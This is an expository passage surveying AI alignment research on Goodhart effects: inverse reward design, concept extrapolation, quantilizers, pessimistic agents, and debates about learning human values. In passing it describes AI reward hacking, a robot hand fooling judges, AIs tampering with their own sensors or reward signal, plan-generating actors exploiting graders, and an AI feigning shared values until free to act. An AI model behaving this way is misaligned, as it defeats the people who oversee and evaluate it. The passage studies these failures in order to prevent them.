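where β expresses how good the robot believes the designer to be at this. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. The training map has no lava, so a true reward that penalizes lava and one that ignores it would both make Alice's written reward equally good. The robot concludes that the written reward is strong evidence about dirt and grass and no evidence at all about lava.

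Being uncertain about the reward isn't enough to keep the robot off lava. Suppose it considers three reward functions equally likely, and they differ only in the reward for stepping on lava, which is 5, 0 or −5. The average is 0, so a robot that maximizes the posterior mean will cross the lava whenever that route is shorter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot plan for the worst case among a sample of possible reward functions. In this example, it would count the lava as −5 and go around.

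They tested this in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and 5 percent of the test map was lava. In one version, the robot had a feature that indicated lava, but the designer had set its weight without having seen lava. In another, two sensors agreed during training but disagreed about lava, which one registered as grass and the other as the target. This imitates a game in which points and winning go together until someone finds a loophole. In the harder versions, the robot had no lava indicator and received only 50 raw numbers for each square.

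Robots that inferred the designer's intent touched lava in a much smaller share of runs than robots that took the reward literally, even without a lava indicator. With every method, the robot touched lava in more runs when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labeled lava as the target and the robot could no longer see what the classifier had missed.

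The robot avoids lava only because lava is unfamiliar, so it would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the solution to be having the robot ask its designer. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), Mindermann, Shah and colleagues had the robot ask which of several reward functions the designer preferred, with questions chosen to be as informative as possible. The robot did substantially better in test environments than it did with the original method.

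Planning for the worst case also needs a reference point for judging how bad an outcome is. The experiments compared several, and the robot did best when it measured outcomes against its average experience in training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspected that this worked because the two maps were very similar. They also warned that the method can't be expected to work unless the robot considers a reward close to the true one. Their model of the designer allowed for random mistakes but not systematic ones.

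### What people know and the agent doesn't

The lava example shows that uncertainty can leave an agent's behavior unchanged. *All I know is Goodhart*, an essay by the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, generalizes this point. Suppose true value equals the proxy plus an unknown error, and every possible error is as likely as its opposite. The errors then cancel, and the agent maximizes the proxy just as it would without uncertainty.

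Armstrong argues that people's uncertainty about their values is not symmetric like this. A factory that is supposed to make nails might count straight pieces of metal instead. The opposite error would mean that the true goal was twice the number of pieces of metal minus the number of nails, which nobody wants. People who worry about Goodhart's law believe that maximizing the proxy makes things worse than leaving them alone. An agent can use this belief to infer hidden costs. If full optimization would raise the proxy from 10 to 1,000 but leave things no better than at the start, the hidden costs must be at least 990. A more powerful agent could raise the proxy further and would have to infer larger hidden costs.

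This one piece of knowledge may not help much. A reader of the essay objected that the agent could look for another plan that the warning doesn't cover and that has nearly as high a proxy score. Armstrong agreed that a single bit of information has a limited effect, and planned to add more.

Whether an uncertain agent hedges can depend on whether it expects diminishing returns. Suppose a robot has ten turns to spend on two squares. It thinks there is a 51 percent chance that people care only about time spent on the left square, and a 49 percent chance that they care only about the right. If each turn on the square people care about is worth 1, the robot's best plan is to spend all ten on the left, for an expected value of 5.1, even though letting a difference of 2 percentage points decide everything looks like a Goodhart effect. If the value is instead the square root of the number of turns,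 ten turns on the left are worth 0.51 × 3.16, or about 1.6, while five on each square are worth about 2.2, so the robot hedges, though it is just as uncertain as before. If human values have diminishing returns and the agent doesn't know it, the agent will go to extremes that people have good reason to fear.

Armstrong works through a larger case in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, with 1,005 variables that people might care about, all starting at zero. The agent knows that people care about 5 particular variables and exactly 100 of the other 1,000, but it doesn't know which 100. It has a budget of 1,000, and each variable rises to the square root of the amount put into it, so putting in 200 raises a variable to about 14.

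An agent told to maximize the average of the 5 known variables puts 200 into each and nothing into the rest, which leaves the other 100 things people care about at zero. If the agent instead maximizes the expected average of all 105 things, it also invests something in each unknown variable, because each has a 1 in 10 chance of being one that matters. If all the variables are equally easy to raise, the known ones end up at about 8 and the unknown ones at about 0.8. The average over the things people care about rises from 0.67 to 1.17.

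Armstrong then makes some of the unknown variables "stiff", meaning much harder to raise. The agent neglects these almost completely, because it can make up for low scores on them by raising the easier variables. People would object that a world with plenty of most good things but none of some essential one may be terrible. Armstrong therefore redefines the goal as the lowest value among the 105 variables that matter, so that a surplus of one can't compensate for the lack of another.

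The agent still doesn't know which variables matter, and its behavior now depends on how many are stiff:

| Number of stiff variables | Chance that people care about at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 40 | 99% |

When there are only a few stiff variables, the agent mostly bets that none of them matters and spends its budget on the rest. The bet gets worse as the number of stiff variables grows, because neglecting even one that matters holds the score down. With about 40, the agent is nearly certain to lose the bet, so it has to treat every variable as if people cared about it and raises all 1,005 to the same level. The overall score is lower because stiff variables take more of the budget to raise, but the agent no longer sacrifices anything that might be essential. It still maximizes expected utility in the usual way, and only the information in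 its goal has changed.

This agent got a lot of help. It had a complete list of what people might care about, and it knew that more of each thing was never worse. Armstrong acknowledges that both are hard to supply in practice. Readers added that raising one variable may damage another, and that the calculation may be impossible with a realistic number of variables. To the objection that strong optimization can change how the known variables relate to what people want, Armstrong replied that an agent which expected this would become more cautious. That is true, but someone has to tell the agent to expect it or give it a way to find out. (Armstrong's later work deals with cases where the variables themselves stop making sense.)

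Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, suggests how an agent might account for values its designers didn't list. A robot crossing a room loses 1 point for every turn it takes. After its designers add a penalty of 100 for running over a baby, it avoids the baby but crushes vases. If they also penalized crushing vases, it would run over something else they hadn't listed. Armstrong proposes that the robot treat the baby as one example of the things people don't want crushed. If it learns from other examples that people value about one object in six, at 10 points each, it can compare the extra turns on a longer route with the expected loss from crushing objects on a shorter one. A route that takes nine turns and crushes two unknown objects has an expected score of −9 − 10 × 2/6, or about −12.3.

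The designers may also be overconfident. In Armstrong's example, they first say that one object in twelve matters, then revise this to one in nine and then to one in six. They stop there, though in hindsight they would say one in three. The robot can detect that every correction raised the estimate, and move to one in three before the designers do.

Armstrong calls this last part of the proposal underdeveloped. In the comments, the researcher Wei Dai asked how the AI would discover a mistake about which its designers had expressed no doubt. Dai also worried that an AI that stays uncertain forever would waste resources on things people might value but don't. Armstrong accepted that waste as a way to avoid something worse. This is reasonable if human values have strongly diminishing returns, as Armstrong believes, because a world that gets most things roughly right would then be only slightly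 worse than a perfect one.

### Would a capable AI foresee the problem?

So far designers have had to build in the agent's caution, but a capable AI might supply much of it by itself. The optimizer's curse is an ordinary statistical problem, and any AI that does good scientific research has to deal with it. Such an AI must weigh several hypotheses, recognize when it is using a model outside the conditions in which the model works, and discount a result that stands out only because it searched through a million candidates. An AI with these skills would presumably also apply them to its model of human values, while one without them would keep getting its science wrong, which would limit the harm it could do.

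Suppose option A is almost certainly worth 1. Option B is worth 12 if the AI's preferred hypothesis is right and −1,000 if a rival is right, and the AI gives the rival a 1 percent chance. B is worth 1.88 on average, so it looks better than A. But if the rival's chance is really 1.2 percent, B is worth about −0.14 on average. An AI that understands how rough its probabilities are will take A for now and look for a safe way to learn more about B. For example, an AI that meets lava for the first time might notice the heat and throw in a twig before trying to cross.

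The argument applies to preferences as much as to lava. An AI that wants to do what people want has a reason to study human preferences and to avoid changes so large that it cannot predict how people would feel about them. Its designers would not need to foresee every Goodhart effect, because the AI would foresee them better than they could.

This argument is strong for mistakes that the AI itself would regard as mistakes, which come from the gap between its estimate U and its formal target T. It is weaker for the gap between T and people's true values V. It also assumes that the AI reasons about its own goal as a careful scientist would, and it isn't clear that training a neural network to score well with a reward model produces such an AI. Even an AI that reasoned this way would have no reason to consider the hovering robot hand a failure if its target were the judges' approval.

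## The view that values must be extended cautiously to new situations

An agent's uncertainty protects people only from options that the agent recognizes as doubtful. Armstrong came to see that recognition as the central problem. In his view, a learned value usually works well enough in the conditions where the AI learned it, but becomes dangerous when the concepts behind it stop applying. Strong optimization is one possible cause. A safe AI would notice that conditions had changed and extend its values cautiously.

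### When a concept breaks down

*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of death. Before the 20th century, death meant that the heart had stopped. This was easy to check, and the other signs of death came with it. The person never responded again, and the brain began to decay. Then surgeons learned to transplant hearts, and someone whose heart had stopped could be up and about the next day. A police AI trained on the old concept would arrest the surgeons. People now generally go by brain death instead, and they would have to change the definition again if medicine found a way to rebuild brains.

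Franklin and colleagues think that almost every concept outside mathematics is like this. Each is a label for a collection of features that usually occur together, and it works until they come apart. Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, who founded the company Aligned AI, use four terms for the problem and its remedy:

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Model splintering | Concepts that are valid in one model of the world break down in the move to another | A stopped heart no longer means that the person is gone for good |
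| Value splintering | A goal or preference becomes invalid because of model splintering | "Prevent deaths" no longer settles whether to allow a transplant |
| Concept extrapolation | Extending a concept from one world-model to another | Redefining death as brain death |
| Value extrapolation | Concept extrapolation where the concept is a value, goal or preference | Working out what "prevent deaths" requires in a hospital that does transplants |

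An AI told to prevent deaths under the old definition could score very well by keeping hearts beating in people whose brains have died. This is a Goodhart effect, mostly an extremal one in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms. A goal can also splinter as the AI itself becomes more capable. In another of Franklin and colleagues' examples, an AI is supposed to reduce carbon dioxide as measured by a network of sensors. The readings are a good guide to the atmosphere until the AI becomes able to tamper with them.

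In Armstrong's formal account, a goal splinters when there are several natural ways to restate it in the AI's new model of the world and they disagree about situations the AI may actually meet. Learning something new doesn't always splinter a goal. For example, a robot might count red objects in a factory where all the red objects are cubes and all the blue ones are eggs. If it starts to notice shape as well as color, "count the red things" and "count the cubes" still give the same total, so its goal is intact. Once blue cubes start to arrive, the two totals differ and the goal has splintered.

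### What the agent should do

The AI first has to detect that features which used to occur together no longer do. It then generates the candidate goals that fit everything it learned before. Finally, it has to act without knowing which candidate is right.

The AI could look for actions that score reasonably well on all the candidates. Armstrong suggests adding up the logarithms of their scores, which builds in diminishing returns. Suppose one plan scores 100 on the first candidate and 1 on the second, while another scores 30 on both. The first plan has the higher raw total, 101 to 60, but the second comes out ahead when the logarithms are added, 6.8 to 4.6. The AI could also ask a person which candidate is right, or hold back. Armstrong wants it to become more conservative the more the candidates disagree.

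In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, the host Daniel Filan pointed out that some candidate extensions of a value have nothing in common. Suppose Filan has always wanted a high bank balance. This preference could extend to always wanting one, or to wanting a high balance until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and a low one after that. Both fit everything he has done so far. Once the blockchain reaches that length, the two are opposites, and averaging them leaves the AI indifferent to his balance. Something in the world is always reaching a new record, so such pairs are always available.

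Armstrong replied that nothing in Filan's behavior suggests a reversal, that human values in general don't flip for no reason, and that people would reject such a flip if asked. Science faces the same problem, because any data also fit a law that reverses tomorrow, and scientists ignore such laws. When Filan asked how to program this, Armstrong proposed scoring candidate values on several criteria, including simplicity and agreement with what people say about how their preferences should behave. That amounts to a prior over values, which somebody has to get right. Armstrong called the conservative combination a placeholder and agreed that it doesn't work for strictly opposed values.

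He also described asking a human as a stopgap for today's systems. Sometimes people don't know the answer either. The idea of human rights has been fairly easy to extend because the line between humans and other animals is fairly clear, but that line would be much less clear if many Neanderthals were still alive.

Armstrong thinks the hard part is getting the right goal onto the AI's list of candidates. An AI trained on videos of happy people might conclude that its goal is to produce such videos, and that hypothesis will always fit the training data perfectly. If the AI is also considering the hypothesis that the goal is actual happy people, most of the problem is solved. Similarly, if the system controlling OpenAI's robot hand had considered both "looks like a grasp" and "is a grasp", it could have asked the judges which one they meant. This approach can therefore address part of the gap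 between the formal target T and people's true values V, which an agent that is uncertain only about T can't do. Armstrong expects that an AI with a good model of the world will find good candidates fairly easily, but he says he has not proved it.

### The coin at the end of the level

Aligned AI tested the procedure on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and other obstacles, and collects a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had shown that agents trained with the coin always at the right end learn to run right, and often run past the coin when it is somewhere else.

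Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end. Their own agent used a method called ACE, for "Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation". After the same kind of training, it explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins for 50 time steps each, without receiving any reward. ACE compared these new images with the old ones and produced two candidate goals, which turned out to correspond to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A "prudent" version then maximized the average of the two. In another version, a person looked at one typical image for each candidate and picked the right one, which is a single bit of information. The researchers tested the trained agents on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins:

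| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after one human answer | 71.70% |

The standard agent barely beats a program that ignores the coin. In one level, the standard agent jumped against the right-hand wall forever with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent turned around and fetched the coin.

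This is a real improvement, but the paper's subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", is too strong. The best agent still missed the coin in 28 percent of levels. Armstrong and colleagues give no score for an agent trained on the true reward in those levels, so it's hard to tell how many misses came from clumsy play rather than a wrong goal. The ACE agent also got some extra training in the new levels. ACE is proprietary, which makes the result hard to check.

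A simpler fix for this game is to vary the coin's position during training. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin at varying positions in the rightmost 20 percent of the level learned to find it anywhere. But the designers had to know to vary the coin's position. Concept extrapolation is appealing because it might work even when designers don't know what to vary.

### Pictures in which two features always coincide

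The other tests use image classifiers, which are easier to study than agents. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of training photos in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier could label these photos perfectly by recognizing either the animals or the backgrounds. The paper's method, DivDis, trains a network with two or more outputs to label the training photos correctly while making the outputs' answers statistically independent on new, unlabeled photos. One output may then learn to classify animals and another backgrounds, and a single labeled photo of a cow on sand shows which one people wanted. When the two features always coincided in training, DivDis with 4 labels from the new setting did better than two conventional methods with 128.

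Aligned AI's own image set has faces with a word written across them. In the labeled images, smiling faces always have "HAPPY" and the others always have "SAD". The unlabeled images include some mismatches, and the program must produce one classifier for expressions and one for words. A program that used the word to answer both would average 75 percent accuracy. According to *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, Aligned AI's method reached 92.5 percent when only a tenth of the unlabeled images were mismatched, whereas DivDis works best when about half are. Working with few mismatches matters because an agent would ideally notice the problem from the first few odd cases.

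Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) published a version of ACE in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. They train two classifiers on the labeled examples, find the unlabeled examples on which the classifiers already disagree most, and train them to disagree more confidently about those. The designers choose a minimum for how often the two features conflict. On six datasets, ACE did best when this minimum was at or not far below the true rate. With the minimum set at 50 percent, it beat the other methods when the features conflicted at least that often, but did poorly when they conflicted less often. Daniels and colleagues found a way to estimate the rate from unlabeled data, though they describe their cutoff as ad hoc.

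They also tried ACE on a problem much closer to a Goodhart effect. An AI may tamper with the measurements of its own work, and a detector has to separate real successes from faked ones. In one of the two datasets, the detector has to judge whether a diamond is still in its vault. The best existing method learns from cases where the measurements contradict one another, which are traces of clumsy tampering. ACE doesn't use those traces, so it might still work on an AI that leaves none. It came within one percentage point of the best method on the diamond data. On the other dataset it was further behind, but it clearly beat the simpler baselines.

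Other researchers have found that these methods are sensitive to design choices. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* reports that using the second-best design choice instead of the best can lower accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, and that generating more candidates doesn't fix this. Averages can also mislead. In 2025, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* showed that models that do better on familiar data also tend to do better on new data overall, but the pattern breaks down on coherent subsets of the new data. A strong optimizer might end up in those subsets.

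The 2026 evidence on language models is thin. In *Value generalisation 2*, Armstrong describes giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a disguised version of the story in which Plato supposedly defined a human as a featherless biped and Diogenes replied by holding up a plucked chicken. In his version, someone holds a creature by the neck and argues that it isn't human because it is small, pale and a bit stupid. Claude recognized the story but assumed the creature was a person and never asked whether it might be the chicken. Armstrong concludes that language models reason well about the concepts they are given but are bad at noticing when the description is wrong. His evidence is a single prompt, which he admits was misleading, and many human readers would probably make the same mistake.

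### Staying close to trusted behavior

Two older proposals limit how far the agent can move from behavior that people already trust, without requiring it to understand what has changed.

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* (2016). A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of plans, such as those competent people would come up with. It ranks the plans by its estimate of their value, U, and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.01, it picks from the 1 percent it ranks highest.

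Restricting the choice to the top 1 percent makes each remaining plan 100 times as likely as before, and no plan can gain more than that. So for any kind of harm,

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the trusted distribution

If one trusted plan in a million leads to disaster, the quantilizer's risk is at most 1 in 10,000. This holds even if U ranks every disastrous plan at the top, and the designers don't need to know what the disaster would be. But if one trusted plan in a hundred leads to disaster, the bound is 100 percent and guarantees nothing.

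The difference shows in Garrabrant's example, where proxy and true value match at every whole number from 0 to 999 but the true value at 1,000 is 0. If the trusted distribution treats all the options as equally likely, the results are as follows:

| Way of choosing | Chance of picking the bad option | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.1% | about 499 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.01 | 10% | about 895 |
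| Quantilizer with q = 0.001 | 99.9% | about 1 |
| Maximizer | 100% | 0 |

The quantilizer performs very well at one setting and terribly at another, and U can't be used to tell which is which. The guarantee also weakens when an agent makes many choices in a row. If harm depends on the whole sequence, two choices with q = 0.01 can make a harmful sequence 10,000 times as likely, and ten can make it 10²⁰ times as likely. Applying the method once to a complete plan is safer.

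The other proposal is the pessimistic agent described in Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). The agent considers many models of how the world works and produces reward. It selects the most probable ones until their combined probability passes a threshold, then judges each plan by whichever of these models gives it the worst outcome. It can also hand a decision to a mentor, who may be a person.

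Suppose three models have probabilities of 70, 25 and 5 percent, and the threshold is 90 percent. The agent then considers the first two. A new plan is worth 0.9 in the first model and 0.1 in the second, while a familiar plan is worth 0.5 in both. The new plan is better on average, but the agent rates it at 0.1 and chooses the familiar one. With a threshold of 60 percent, it would consider only the first model and choose the new plan.

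Cohen and Hutter proved that, for any kind of event that has never happened before, the designers can set the threshold high enough to make the probability that this agent is ever the first to cause it as small as they like. They also proved that the agent's performance eventually becomes at least about as good as the mentor's, while the probability that it still needs to consult the mentor falls to zero.

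The first result works because some models predict that the new event will be followed by the lowest possible reward. Nothing that happens before the event can count against this prediction, so a model that is otherwise accurate stays plausible, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent takes it into account. One such event would be the agent seizing control of its own reward signal, and the designers don't have to list it. However, the agent must already be considering such models, along with a correct model of the world, and how pessimistic it must be depends on the event. The agent is also an idealization that would take far too much computation to build. The protection against an event ends once the mentor has caused it, because the event is then no longer unprecedented.

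Armstrong objects that neither proposal specifies how much caution to use, or when. He wants the agent to be less cautious while its goal is intact and more cautious when the goal splinters.

### Can the agent find a way around its own caution?

Armstrong's alternative depends on detecting the splintering, and the designers have to build or train the detector. Yudkowsky's regress applies here too, because the detector's line between familiar and unfamiliar situations can be wrong, just as a goal can.

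Suppose an AI searches a million plans, of which 10,000 are unfamiliar and score higher than any good plan. A detector that catches 99.9 percent of unfamiliar plans still lets about 10 of them through. Those 10 have the highest scores among the permitted plans, so the AI picks one. As with errors in the value estimate, a wider search makes this problem worse.

In the comments under *Value generalisation 2*, Armstrong answers that the standard ways a goal goes wrong, including Goodhart effects, can be described, so designers can require the AI to avoid them. *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong 2026) gives an example of a warning sign: a candidate goal that has suddenly become very easy to achieve is probably a bad proxy. This would catch the AI that can tamper with its carbon dioxide sensors. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong gave a 40 percent chance that a formula could define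 that sort of tampering well enough to rule it out. Such signs should help more with failures that people already understand than with those nobody has described.

Quantilizers handle this objection better because their guarantee doesn't depend on detecting anything, but the weak point moves to the trusted distribution. Nobody has a complete list of the plans that competent people would make, so in practice the distribution would probably come from a model trained to imitate them. If people would never choose some disastrous plan but the model produces it once in 10,000 tries, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may choose it once in 100. Cohen and Hutter's guarantee has a similar gap, since a practical version would have to use a limited set of models (engineers sometimes take the lowest score from several reward models), and all of them may miss the same danger.

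So the objection refutes any claim that caution removes the problem, but it is weaker against using these methods together. A detector fails badly when the search is very wide, and a quantilizer limits how much the search can favor the bad plans the detector misses. In the example above, if those 10 bad plans make up one in 100,000 of the trusted plans, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing one of them, even without the detector, whereas the maximizer chose one every time.

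### The price of holding back

The limit on harm also limits benefit. If competent people would think of a certain cure once in a billion plans, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will choose it at most once in ten million. Cohen and Hutter's theorem also applies to both good and bad events. The first successful use of a new vaccine is unprecedented, and an agent pessimistic enough to avoid every new kind of disaster may leave that to its mentor too. These agents can improve on people by choosing more carefully among familiar options, but people want advanced AI largely to do things they can't.

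Caution reduced performance somewhat in CoinRun, where the prudent agent, which pursued both candidate goals, had a success rate about 6 percentage points lower than the agent that asked one question. Asking was easy in this case, and the person knew the answer. Holding back is also harmless in a video game, but a driverless car that stops in a tunnel because something looks unfamiliar creates a new danger.

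Armstrong hopes to make this caution less burdensome by having the AI ask better questions. An AI that could tell which unfamiliar features matter to people would ignore a car's new color and ask about the transplant patient. Each answer would teach it something general, so it would need to ask less often. He concedes that an AI that is good at extending values to new situations will probably be good at extending everything else it knows, so the research would make AI more capable as well as safer. For that reason, he wants to do the research soon, while the systems that would gain the ability are still comparatively weak.

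## The view that the target does not have to be hit exactly

Cautious agents are meant to address the gap between what an AI has learned and what people want. Maier and colleagues hold that training always leaves such a gap, and Yudkowsky argues that a powerful optimizer will find it. Some critics accept both claims but deny that the gap has to be fatal, because a close match may be good enough for some kinds of AI. Others doubt that people have exact values for an AI to match.

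### Values as a region

In her 2022 report *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" means existential risk), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts points out that people's values differ and would probably still differ after long reflection. Even one person might end up with different values depending on accidents of how the reflection went. Human values therefore cover a region, not a single point. If an AI's values fell inside that region, the future it brought about should be no worse on average than one that another human chose. That could still be a great loss to someone who cares only about their own ideal future, but such a person has reason to worry about other people as well as AI.

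Grace expects an AI's values to be close to human ones in many cases. A limited number of training examples leaves some error, but more data reduces it. People also learn many of their values from examples, so the errors of a well-trained AI might be no larger than the ordinary differences between people. Grace makes an exception for an AI that understands its situation and pretends to share human values until it is free to act, because its real values could be almost anything.

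Yudkowsky argues that value is fragile, meaning that leaving out one component can ruin the whole. Without boredom, the best possible future might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose hardly looks human. A person listing human values from memory may forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose. But image generators trained on many photographs almost never leave out a nose. Grace posted eight generated faces without picking the good ones, and remembered seeing one real failure elsewhere, a face made of neon green goo. Grace thinks an AI that learned human values as well as these programs have learned faces might act on them better than people do.

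The comparison is good evidence that learning avoids the omissions people make when they write a list. It is weaker evidence about small errors in what the list contains, because a face with a small error is still a face, but a slightly wrong value might lead to a very different outcome. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* gives the example of classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. The two groups are alike in most ways and agree about many ordinary cases, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, whereas negative utilitarians would prefer it empty.

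Grace could answer that this makes powerful people dangerous as well as powerful AI. That is true, but it means an AI's values could be well within the human range and still produce a future most people would hate. Grace acknowledges that nobody knows how close is close enough.

### What a face model scores highest

Nate Soares objected to the face comparison on different grounds. A program that generates faces produces typical ones, but an AI that optimizes looks for extremes. He wanted to see the image that such a model scores as most facelike, and doubted that it would look human.

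The disagreement arises partly because a face model can contain two networks. The generator turns random numbers into images. The discriminator, which helps to train it, scores how much each image looks like a real photograph. Setting all of the generator's random inputs to zero produces a normal-looking face, close to its most typical one. Searching instead among all possible images for the one that the discriminator scores highest can produce an image that doesn't resemble an ordinary photograph at all.

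*Ironing Out the Squiggles* discusses images constructed to make an image classifier extremely confident about nonsense. A network that seems to have learned to recognize birds may have learned some much stranger set of images. Nobody would notice this from ordinary bird photographs, since the network labels those correctly.

A learned model of values is more like the discriminator, because it scores outcomes. Grace's comparison therefore works best for an AI that behaves as a decent person typically would, and Soares's objection applies to an AI that searches for whatever its value model scores highest. Best-of-n sampling combines the two, and the larger n is, the more the result depends on the reward model's errors.

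Defenders of the comparison point out that nobody makes pictures of faces by maximizing a discriminator's score, because it works badly. Engineers could likewise keep an AI's plans close to plans people would recognize, though this would make the AI less useful, as it does with quantilizers.

### An agent that doesn't want the grade

The AI researcher Alex Turner thinks the problem comes from designing agents in which an actor proposes plans, a grader evaluates them, and the actor's only aim is to get a high grade. The grader could be hypothetical, such as the rating Albert Einstein would give a plan after thinking about it for a while. An actor with this aim will look for plans that fool the grader, and Turner is about 95 percent confident that nobody will train a grader that can withstand an actor of comparable intelligence.

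Turner compares two imaginary children whose mother wants them to work hard and behave well. The first wants to do whatever his mother would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, while the second wants to work hard and behave well. They act alike at first. Then the first child discovers that his mother has a crush on his gym teacher and unconsciously gives higher ratings to plans that involve the teacher, so he spends more time near the gym. When he becomes extremely intelligent, he may find that scribbling strange symbols on a blackboard with his head at a certain angle would make his model of his mother return a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The second child could find this out too, but he would have no reason to act on it, because scribbling on a blackboard is not hard work.

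The first child's problem doesn't depend on how complicated his mother's wishes are. Turner notes that a superintelligent actor would exploit a grader even if the task were to pet dogs, plant flowers or play tic-tac-toe. Those goals are easy to describe, so the difficulty must come from making the agent want the grade.

Someone with their own values can still make plans and judge them. A person who thinks of three things to do with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using a grader, but isn't looking for the plan that would get the highest possible fun rating. Turner accepts that the second child can make bad mistakes. After reading some popular neuroscience, the child might ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hardworking. But he isn't looking for such errors, and if he is intelligent he has a reason to avoid them, because he couldn't work if the operation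 killed him.

The sides have different machines in mind:

| Kind of AI | How it decides what to do | What its errors do |
|---|---|---|
| Generator of typical behavior (Grace's faces) | Produces something like its training examples | They appear about as often as they did in testing |
| Agent with its own values (Turner) | Thinks of a few plans and judges them by what it cares about | They mislead it when it comes across them |
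| Maximizer of a learned score (Yudkowsky, Soares) | Searches as widely as it can for the highest score | The search seeks them out |

Turner's critics object that the second child's mother simply installs the right values in him, which nobody knows how to do. If the installed values were slightly different from the ones she wanted, a very intelligent child would pursue those instead and see no mistake in it. A plan that the designers consider an exploit might strike the agent as a clever solution. Considering only three plans isn't enough to make the agent safe either, because the process that generates them may itself have selected for plans that look good.

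Turner offers people as evidence that imperfect values can be good enough. Turner's brother presumably doesn't care about Turner in a mathematically perfect way, yet Turner would expect a valuable future if the brother became a superintelligent dictator (though that might be bad for other reasons). Billions of people care about one another's wishes without an exact model of them. One objection is that evolution built this ability into people over many generations. Turner answers that this explains how the ability came about, not how it works, and that engineers might be able to copy it. The argument gives a reason to doubt that every imperfection is fatal, but it relies on imagining how people would behave with powers no one has ever had. Turner has since called this presentation of the argument somewhat confused.

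The argument also covers only errors that an agent looks for. OpenAI's robot hand did not need to want the judges' approval, or even to represent the judges. Training made hovering more frequent because hovering got high scores, so the grader's error affected what the hand learned even if the hand never looked for that error. Turner explicitly excludes grades given during training from the criticism, because an agent that earns reward for something does not necessarily come to want the reward. That distinction matters for an intelligent agent's later plans, but errors in the grades can still shape what the agent learns to value.

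### The same behavior and opposite preferences

These arguments assume that there is a right answer for the AI to come close to. If the AI has to find that answer by watching what people do, it faces a problem that no amount of watching can solve. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe it with three quantities:

- The policy π is what a person does in every possible situation.
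- The reward function R is what the person wants.
- The planner p is whatever turns wants into actions, including all of the person's biases and mistakes.

An explanation of someone's behavior is a pair (p, R), a planner and a reward function that together produce the person's policy π, so that p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the AI knows π completely, so further observation can't teach it anything. They prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π, namely the planner that ignores R and always does what π prescribes.

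Suppose a person has a choice of tea or coffee every morning and always takes tea. Several explanations fit this behavior perfectly:

| Reading of the person | Value of tea | Value of coffee | What a helpful AI should bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational: takes whatever has the highest value | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Fully anti-rational: takes whatever has the lowest value | −1 | 0 | Coffee |
| Indifferent: takes tea no matter what it is worth | 0 | 0 | Either |
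| Creature of habit: would enjoy coffee more but never thinks of it | 0 | 1 | Coffee |

Every explanation has an opposite like the one in the second row. If −p is the planner that treats each reward function as if it were its negative, then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. The two minus signs cancel, so both explanations give the same behavior, but in the opposite one the person is trying to avoid everything they wanted in the original.

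An AI that accepts all these readings can't guarantee a small loss by compromising between them. If values run from −1 to 1, the worst possible mistake is to bring coffee to someone who values tea at 1 and coffee at −1, for a loss of 2. An AI that tosses a coin each morning to choose the drink loses 1 on average with that person, and no other rule guarantees a smaller average loss with every possible person. Armstrong and Mindermann take from earlier work on corrupted rewards the general result that, whatever the AI does, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some reward function that fits the person's behavior.

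Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when many theories fit their data, doesn't help here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program for a person's behavior has 1,000,000 bits. Applying an explanation's planner to its reward function produces the behavior, so if that step takes 100 bits, no explanation can be shorter than 999,900 bits. The indifferent reading consists of the behavior plus a short instruction to ignore the reward function, so it might take 1,000,100 bits, which is close to the minimum. The fully rational reading, on which people want exactly what they do, and the fully anti-rational one are also almost as simple as an explanation can be.

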